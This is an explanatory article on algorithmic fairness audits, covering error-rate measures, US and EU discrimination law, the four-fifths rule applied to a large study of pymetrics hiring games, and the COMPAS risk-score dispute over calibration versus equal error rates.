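# Algorithmic fairness audits: the record of discrimination in predictive machine learning

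## Predictive systems, discrimination and audits: the basic ideas

Algorithmic fairness audits test whether a computer system that scores or sorts people puts some groups at a disadvantage without good reason. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets credit, employers to choose whom to interview, courts to estimate who may offend again, and welfare agencies to flag claims that may be fraudulent. American psychologists and statisticians debated what makes a test fair during the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and then largely dropped the subject. Computer scientists revived it in the 2010s, when machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) had begun to influence decisions about credit, jobs and bail.

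An invented loan application brings in most of the vocabulary.

### From past loans to a decision

A predictive system is a model that gives each person a score or class, which an organisation then uses to make a decision about them. For example, a lender might use one to refuse a bus driver's online application for a small loan within seconds.

The lender built the model from past data, say the records of 50,000 loans it had made over ten years. Each record holds input features, which are facts the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts, time in the current job and missed payments. Each record also holds a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted.

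The lender had to choose that label, and could have counted a default after one missed payment or only after three, or predicted profit instead. Lenders constructed the idea of creditworthiness to solve a problem of their own. The *Introduction* to an online textbook on fairness in machine learning points out that it is not an intrinsic property that people have or lack.

The next step is training, in which a program adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's predictions match the labels in the old records as closely as possible. Missed payments may raise the predicted risk a lot, for example, while a long spell in one job may lower it a little. Nobody writes these rules by hand, and the program will pick up any pattern that improves the match, whether it reflects a cause, a coincidence or an old injustice in the records. The developer then checks the model on loans kept out of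 the training data.

When the bus driver applies, the model turns the driver's features into a score of 0.34, an estimated 34% chance of default. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, a cut-off above which it refuses. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a simplified bank that earns $300 on each loan repaid and loses $700 on each default. On those figures, a loan breaks even when the chance of default is 30%, since 0.7 × $300 equals 0.3 × $700. A lender that wants only profit therefore sets its threshold at 0.30. It refuses the bus driver, on whom it would expect to lose $40, but lends to an applicant with a score of 0.29, whose estimated risk is only slightly lower.

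### Counting the mistakes

The lender will never learn whether the bus driver would have repaid, because the driver got no loan. To count the model's mistakes, the lender has to use people whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it applies the 0.30 threshold to 1,000 past loans that were not used in training, 200 of which ended in default.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
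| Model predicted default | 120 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 220 |
| Model predicted repayment | 80 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. "Positive" means that the model predicted the outcome it was built to detect, which may be bad for the person concerned. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for software developers, that outcome is spam, and a false positive is a legitimate email sent to the spam folder. In the loan example it is default, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender would have turned away. A hiring tool may instead predict which candidates are suitable, and then a false positive benefits the applicant. Anyone reading an audit has to check which outcome it counts as positive.

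Auditors draw several rates from the table, and each divides by a different group of people.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flagged. The model flagged 100 of the 800 borrowers who repaid, so the rate is 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed, here 80 of 200 defaulters, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged people who had the outcome, here 120 of 220, or about 55%. The false positive rate matters to borrowers who would repay, and a loan officer can use precision to judge how far to trust a flag.

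Overall accuracy is less informative than one might expect. This model is correct for 820 of 1,000 borrowers, but predicting that no one would default would be correct for 800. The model is still commercially useful, even though it is wrong about 180 people. If the bank earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, lending to all 1,000 borrowers would earn it $100,000, while lending only to the 780 unflagged borrowers would earn it $154,000.

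Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the lender refuses only applicants who score above 0.50, the model flags fewer people, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. A threshold can eliminate both only if the scores of good and bad borrowers don't overlap, and Wattenberg and colleagues describe overlap as far more common.

All of this assumes a system that gives a definite answer about a person, which someone can later compare with what happened. Some authors call such systems "analytical" or "traditional" AI to distinguish them from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content and include the large language models behind chatbots. When a language model writes a reference letter, there is no recorded outcome against which to mark the letter right or wrong, so the table above cannot be filled in. Generated content can also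 cause other harms, for instance by repeating stereotypes. The distinction depends more on how a system is used than on how it is built. If an employer gives a language model a stack of CVs and asks for a ranking, the model is being used as a predictive system and an auditor can test it as one.

### What the law means by discrimination

A higher error rate or a lower approval rate becomes a legal matter when it affects a protected group. Members of such a group share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts differential treatment. The protected traits vary by statute. US credit law, for example, covers marital status and the receipt of public assistance, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute, lists neither.

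American law uses two concepts of discrimination, both described in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact does not require intent. It occurs when a practice that looks neutral has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group without sufficient justification.

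The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees at a power plant challenged their employer's job requirements. According to the textbook's legal chapter, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the company had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. The Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, even if the employer meant no harm. Employers could still use tests that measured the ability to do the job.

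The first idea is hard to apply to predictive systems. The case would be simple if the bus driver's lender had entered race as a feature and raised the predicted risk of Black applicants. Developers seldom do that, and one who wanted to discriminate could instead use a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait but isn't the trait itself. It is also unclear whose intention should count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists three candidates: the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and built the system, and the users. Discussion of algorithms focuses mainly on disparate impact because outcomes are easier to observe than intentions.

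A disparate impact claim has three steps. Employment is a more stable example than credit, because a federal rule removed the doctrine from US credit regulation on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule is part of a wider political dispute. Suppose a chain of shops uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay in the job, and interviews those with the highest scores.

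1. Disparity. A rejected applicant shows that the practice selects one group, say women, at a substantially lower rate than another.
2. Business justification. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might produce figures showing that high scorers do stay longer and that turnover is costly.
3. Less discriminatory alternative. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another available practice that meets its legitimate needs with less disparate impact. A model that ignores gaps in a CV, and predicts length of stay just as well, would be a candidate.

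Scholars disagree about how much the second step protects applicants when the practice is a machine-learning model. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose argument the legal chapter summarises, think employers can easily justify such models because the models are designed to find correlations, and a model counts as justified if it predicts a label plausibly connected with the job. Pauline Kim thinks the statute itself is strong enough to reach discriminatory models, and that the problem is the case law, which courts developed for written tests. An applicant must identify the specific practice that caused the gap, which is hard when a model combines hundreds of features. At the third step, applicants can rarely build the better model that would win their case, because they cannot see the employer's business or data.

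The law limits how an employer may correct a disparity it notices. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because Black candidates passed at a lower rate and the city feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had qualified sued, and the Court found that discarding their results was itself disparate treatment. Kim reads the decision as based on the harm to people who had already spent time and money preparing for the exam. On that reading, an employer may still change its model before anyone has applied.

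European Union law has a similar pair of concepts. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. It resembles disparate treatment, except that the claimant need not prove intent. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the organisation can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The necessity requirement covers much of what US law leaves to the third step, since a practice is hard to call necessary when a milder one would do. But the organisation must prove the whole justification in Europe, while in the United States the person complaining has to find the alternative.

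### Why a gap is not proof

Both legal systems treat a disparity as the start of an inquiry. In the loan example, suppose the 1,000 test borrowers belong to two groups of 500, and at the 0.30 threshold the model flags 80 people in one group and 140 in the other. Then 84% of the first group and 72% of the second would get loans.

With 500 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though it easily could with 25 in each. The second group may carry more debt and default more often, by about as much as the scores imply. The lender would then argue that it is responding to risk, and the dispute would be about whether that risk justifies the gap and whether another model could narrow it. But the same gap could arise even if both groups were equally risky. In an example by Wattenberg and colleagues, a "blue" and an "orange" group are equally likely to repay, but their credit scores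 are distributed differently, so a single profit-maximising threshold for both gives the orange group fewer loans. An auditor cannot distinguish these two situations from approval rates alone and also needs to know who repaid.

Some unexplained gaps also matter more than others. In 2016 journalists mapped the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. They found that in many US cities these areas covered more than double the share of the white population that they covered of the Black population. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. The textbook's *Introduction* suggests asking whether such a disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. It notes that favouring ZIP codes that end in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry. The racial disparity matters because it may prolong a long history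 of segregation.

Equal selection rates can also be misleading. An employer might hire the same share of applicants from two groups but choose carefully from one and at random from the other.

### Who carries out audits

A fairness audit is a systematic test of whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently without justification. It collects thousands of decisions to find patterns that a person whom the system turns down can't see from a single decision. That person usually gets no reasons either; in the United States, only credit law requires some explanation.

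Developers are best placed to audit a system because they hold the model, the training data and the outcomes, but they can also keep the results to themselves. Amazon found in 2015 that a CV-screening tool it had built was penalising women's applications, and the public learned of this only in 2018, from the press. A company may instead hire an outside auditor, who is somewhat more independent but relies on the company for access and often for the scope of the test.

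Regulators can demand records and go to court. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its advertising system steered housing adverts to Facebook users by race, and Meta quickly agreed to add a second algorithm to rebalance who saw them. Academic researchers and journalists usually lack these powers and must work from public records, leaked or purchased data, or test applications they submit themselves. The reporters who mapped Amazon's delivery areas documented the racial pattern without knowing how the company's system worked, or even how much it used machine learning.

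## Unequal selection rates: the four-fifths rule and hiring tools

In the loan example, the lender approved 84% of applicants in one group and 72% in the other. These percentages are selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who receive the favourable result. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the second group, that is 0.72 / 0.84, or about 0.86.

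Selection rates are easy to measure because an auditor needs only each applicant's group and the decision. The auditor doesn't have to wait to see who repaid a loan or did well in a job.

### The rule and its significance test

In 1978 the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with other federal agencies. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a disparity large enough to deserve scrutiny. The loans' ratio of 0.86 would pass if the rule applied to lending.

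A ratio means little when few people apply. With 25 applicants in each group, rates of 84% and 72% amount to 21 people and 18 people, and three decisions account for the whole gap. Auditors therefore add a significance test, commonly the pooled two-sample z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying selection rate, *p*, and estimates *p* by dividing everyone selected by everyone who applied. Then it compares the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce:

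z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. The lender approved 780 of 1,000 people, so *p* is 0.78. With 500 people in each group, the denominator is about 0.026, and z is 0.12 / 0.026, or 4.6. With 25 in each group, z is about 1.0. By convention, a gap is significant when z reaches 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

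The ratio measures the size of the disparity, and z measures how hard it is to attribute to chance. The loan example passes the four-fifths rule even though its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. In a very large applicant pool, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant: if an employer selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, with 50,000 applicants in each, z is 6.3 and the ratio is 0.96.

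The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and the result depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. The lender refused 16% of the first group and 28% of the second, so it refused the second group 1.75 times as often. When most applicants are approved, a large relative difference in refusal rates barely changes the ratio of approval rates.

An impact ratio can change even if the model stays the same, such as when the employer moves the cut-off score or different people apply. In a disparate impact claim, a low ratio supports only the first step, showing that a disparity exists.

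The rule's official standing is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

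### Four million applications to one vendor

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which covers a sample of 18 vendors of hiring tests, reports that vendors seldom disclose how they try to keep their tests unbiased. The largest exception is pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. It gave its records to outside researchers under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

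The games are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. An applicant plays 12 or 16 of them, and the software turns the play into input features. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, so a new applicant scores well by playing the way those employees did. Scores range from 0 to 1, and in the analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

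On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and no employer could read them all. However, they did not observe who got an interview or a job, and some clients divided the scores into finer bands.

With all positions combined, no racial group falls below the four-fifths line. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

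| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, because hundreds of significance tests will produce some positive results by luck. The correction ranks the results from the least to the most likely to have arisen by chance and requires stronger evidence than a single test would. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results that pass, so perhaps four of the 82 positions would be flukes. It also discards some real disparities. The researchers note that the uncorrected count of 136 may still matter to a regulator, since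 an agency investigating one employer would not run 772 tests.

The results varied by occupation. Before correction, 15 of the 48 computer and mathematical positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 5 of 64 in sales. Gender differences were much rarer. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

### Applications, applicants and missing data

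Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact, or 25.87% of all their applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. For Asian applicants, the shares were 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants. The shares of applicants are higher because a person who applied to several positions is counted if any one of them had adverse impact.

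Some accounts of the study have confused shares of applications with shares of applicants. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, gave the correct share of applications in the article, but the headline presented it as a share of Black applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), made the same error with both the Black and the Asian figures. HR Dive, a trade publication, distinguished between the two measures.

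Neither share shows how many people lost an opportunity, because the models also recommended many Black applicants for these positions. The study's shortfall figure comes closer to showing this. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The Asian shortfall is larger because Asian applicants submitted about five times as many applications.

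A given gap is easier to confirm statistically when thousands of people apply than when 40 do, so the test tends to pick out the busiest positions. This may partly explain why 10.6% of the tested positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

All of these figures leave out the roughly 60% of applicants with no recorded race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions could not be tested for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted adverse impact, because they cannot count affected people who did not state their race or disparities in untested positions. That is plausible for the totals, but the direction of the error in any single position is harder to guess, because people who disclose their race may score differently from those who don't. The missing data also depends on employers, who each decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic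 data.

The applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, while 54% gave none. The study applies an American rule and American racial categories to all the applicants, so its count of positions with adverse impact is not a count of possible violations of US law.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI illustrates the difference between pooled and separate results with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

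| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 720 of 900 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.88 |
| Finance job | 90 of 300 (30%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 810 of 1,200 (67.5%) | 750 of 1,200 (62.5%) | 0.93 |

For the finance job, the model recommended Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, and chance is not a plausible explanation (z = 9.0). Yet the pooled rates favour Black applicants, because three quarters of them applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommended most people, while three quarters of the white applicants applied for the more selective finance job. The pooled rates therefore reflect both how the model treated each group and which job each group applied for.

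Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of every group and the finance model 30% of every group, but now three quarters of the Black applicants want the finance job and three quarters of the white applicants want the warehouse job. The pooled rates are then 42.5% and 67.5%, a ratio of 0.63, even though each model recommends both groups at the same rate.

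Pooling the pymetrics data seems to dilute the disparities more than it cancels them. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after correction, too few to offset much of the 82. The pooled selection rate was still 5.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance across some 155,000 applications from Black applicants and more than 600,000 from white applicants. The pooled data pass the four-fifths rule because the ratio of the two rates stays above 0.8.

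One legal reason to test each position separately is that the guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job. Bommasani and colleagues call an analysis based only on pooled data an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the guidelines. Separate tests also reflect what applicants experience, since someone rejected for a finance job isn't helped by another company's model that accepts more applicants for warehouse jobs.

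The case against testing each position separately is mainly statistical. Positions with few applicants produce erratic ratios and weak tests, and an auditor who checks hundreds of them must either accept false alarms or raise the standard of proof and miss real disparities. If every position had a ratio of 0.75 but only a few dozen applicants, an auditor might not confirm adverse impact in any of them, although the combined data would show a consistent pattern. Pooling the data makes sense for questions about the vendor's methods, such as whether its models tend to favour one group, provided the auditor adjusts for which jobs people apply for.

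Grouping similar jobs hid most of the disparities here. When the researchers combined positions by broad occupation, the average ratios fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, and note that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

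### Why earlier checks had found no problem

pymetrics had not ignored fairness. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) told clients that it removed bias from each of its algorithms and made frequent checks once real applicants were using them. Its own researchers had also published an analysis of 60 jobs at 26 North American employers, with about 400,000 candidates. The average ratio of Black to white selection rates was 0.93.

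Bommasani and colleagues object that this earlier work reported only aggregate results. The ratios averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a few of the 60 jobs quite likely had ratios below 0.8. The two analyses therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

An outside audit had also gone well for pymetrics. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a summer 2020 audit of whether the company's software did what pymetrics said it did before a model was released. The company paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though it states that they did not materially write or alter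 the audit's methods or results.

The pymetrics software tested each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and gender. It applied the four-fifths rule with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it calculated the ratios correctly and didn't use demographic data as an input. They then acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated employee data, but could not get a biased model past the test. A data scientist at the company could in principle have skipped the test, because the release system did not repeat it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

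Models that passed such a test still produced adverse impact in 82 positions, most likely because the people used to test them differed from the people who applied. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. A model can pass with 10,000 past players and fail with applicants for a graduate scheme in finance, who may differ from those players in age, education and other ways. The auditors considered later checks on real applicants a sensible safeguard, because pymetrics said it would withdraw and replace any model that failed one, but they had agreed to leave those checks out of the audit. Even a prompt replacement would not help applicants whom the old model had already turned down.

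Employers may not have understood how narrow the audit was. In *Q&A*, an interview by Smith (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, said the results surprised her because she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. She thought that when buyers read that a product has passed an audit, they tend to take the claim at face value. Lichtenberg reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

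The data do not show why the disparities arose. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is linked to race. For instance, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may view risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that many of the employees pymetrics trained its models on came from workforces that were not very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence, so Stanford HAI goes too far in stating that the tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require comparing selections made with the tools to those the same employers would have made without them.

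### Rejected by every employer

A shared vendor can also affect individuals, whatever their race. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the models recommend a person for none of the positions they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to exactly four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. The second figure is striking, but it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to ten positions.

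Some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if each decision were independent. Under that assumption, an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere is the product of the rejection rates of the positions they applied to. For example, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The researchers used each position's actual rate and found that systemic rejection exceeded the expected level at every number of applications.

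The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company. The few applicants who applied to different companies using the same model got the same score each time. More often, the employers had different models, but those models all used the same game results. pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several companies for most of a year.

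The researchers also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They took a random sample of 1,000 applicants, obtained usable results for 939, and ran them through 495 models. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52. But no one applies for every job, and when the researchers limited each person to models connected to their actual choices through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

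It is less clear that the shared vendor is to blame. Real applicants differ in ability, and a person who suits none of the jobs they apply for might fail everywhere even if every employer used a different test. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections looked statistically independent. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons the same person might keep failing, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the vendor than it first appears. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality, and that this affects their findings on systemic rejection.

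### Whether the games predict job performance

The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so the findings on adverse impact do not depend on applicant quality. Applicant quality does matter to the legal consequences, because an employer whose model fails the rule can still defend it as job related. That defence would depend on whether people who score well in the games go on to do the job well, and the 2026 study has no data on this. The study also cannot show whether pymetrics could have built a model with a smaller disparity that served the employer equally well.

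The 2020 audit did not assess whether the games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter at work. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, considered those questions beyond their expertise. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of results from its own validation studies, and they urged the company to publish it.

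## Unequal error rates: risk scores and face recognition

An auditor who knows people's actual outcomes can use a confusion matrix for each group to see whom the errors affect. The researchers who studied pymetrics did not know the outcomes. Two careful analysts can compare the matrices in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about the same score, as happened in 2016 with COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending.

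### Calibration, precision and error rates

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. Under a calibrated score, if 60% of the men who score 8 out of 10 reoffend, 60% of the women who score 8 do too.

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, means that among the people flagged for scoring above the threshold, the same share in each group goes on to have the outcome.

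Equal error rates start from what people did: each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Calibration and equal precision are easy to confuse, but a calibrated score can have different precision in different groups. Suppose a system flags people who have either of two scores, and in every group the lower score means a 50% risk and the higher score an 80% risk. If one group's flagged members are split evenly between the two scores, precision for that group is 65%. If four fifths of another group's flagged members have the lower score, precision for that group is 56%.

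### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which turns a defendant's questionnaire answers and other information into risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched names and dates of birth to public criminal records. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Arrests are a flawed record of crime. The reporters treated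 a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The error rates cover 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

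Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who were not arrested again to have a medium or high score. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

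Northpointe rejected the analysis in a letter that ProPublica quoted in its original story. The company's later technical reply argued that the relevant test was precision, meaning the share of people with medium or high scores who were arrested again, and that these scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's table largely supports this. Among people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Among people with low scores, the figures were 35% and 29%. Black defendants were therefore arrested again slightly more often than white defendants in the same score category, which is evidence against the idea that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' risk of arrest.

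COMPAS was much less well calibrated for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Other researchers have found faults in ProPublica's work, but these do not overturn its central contrast. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year sample, which kept some reoffenders whom ProPublica's own cut-off date should have excluded. The error inflates the rates of reoffending and the precision, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. A separate argument concerns ProPublica's statistical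 model, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score after adjustment for prior crimes, later arrests, age and gender. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the secret formula from public data, and its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. They also suggest that many COMPAS scores may be miscalculated, which would be a different kind of unfairness.

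### Why both sides could be right

The two sides' figures can both be correct because the groups had different base rates (the share of people who were rearrested). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the base rate determines the relationship between precision and the error rates.

Take a group of N people with base rate *p*, so that Np of them reoffend. The system misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) and correctly flags the other Np(1 − FNR). These correct flags make up a share PPV (the precision, or positive predictive value) of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

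FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The system catches 300 of them and flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The system catches 180 of them and flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate is 120 out of the 700 who do not reoffend, or about 17%.

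The formula also shows roughly how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. Across all defendants in ProPublica's sample, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If both groups had matched those figures, their different base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were further apart, at 45% and 23%, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

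Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three criteria: calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

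In Chouldechova's formula, the conflict also disappears when the base rate *p* is the same in both groups, or when precision is 100% and there are no false positives. But error rates can still differ when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 40% risk, while another group is split evenly between 20% and 60%. Both base rates are 40%, but a calibrated score with a threshold of 50% flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

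### Which measure should count

The argument for calibration is that a judge who sees a risk score of 8 needs to know what it means. If an 8 means different things for different groups, the judge has a reason to take race or sex into account when reading it. With a calibrated score, a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard of risk.

Calibration alone is a weak safeguard, however, because a crude score can satisfy it. A lender could score every applicant by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore income and payment history. The scores might be calibrated for each racial group, yet the lender would refuse reliable borrowers who live in poor areas, and a lender who wanted to exclude a minority could choose this method for that reason. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make this point in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), although they also criticise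 error-rate comparisons.

People who favour equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes. A defendant who would not have reoffended is not helped by the score being equally precise for all groups. If Black defendants in that position are twice as likely to be in jail awaiting trial, they and their families suffer more from the system's errors.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a group's error rates depend on both how the system treats its members and how risk is distributed among them. For example, a perfectly calibrated score might give everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and a court might detain everyone at 60%.

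| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Detained people who would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not have reoffended | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is still three times as high in group A. Worse, the police could lower that rate by arresting more people from group A for trivial reasons. If they arrested another 500 people at 20% risk, 400 of whom would not reoffend, the rate would fall from 33% to 20%, though nobody would be better off.

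In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A system that reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance exceeds one half seems as fair as any prediction could be. But if the rooms hold different mixtures of coins, the system's error rates will differ between them, and usually its precision will too. Hedden concludes that, of the standard measures he considers, all but calibration can be violated by a fair system.

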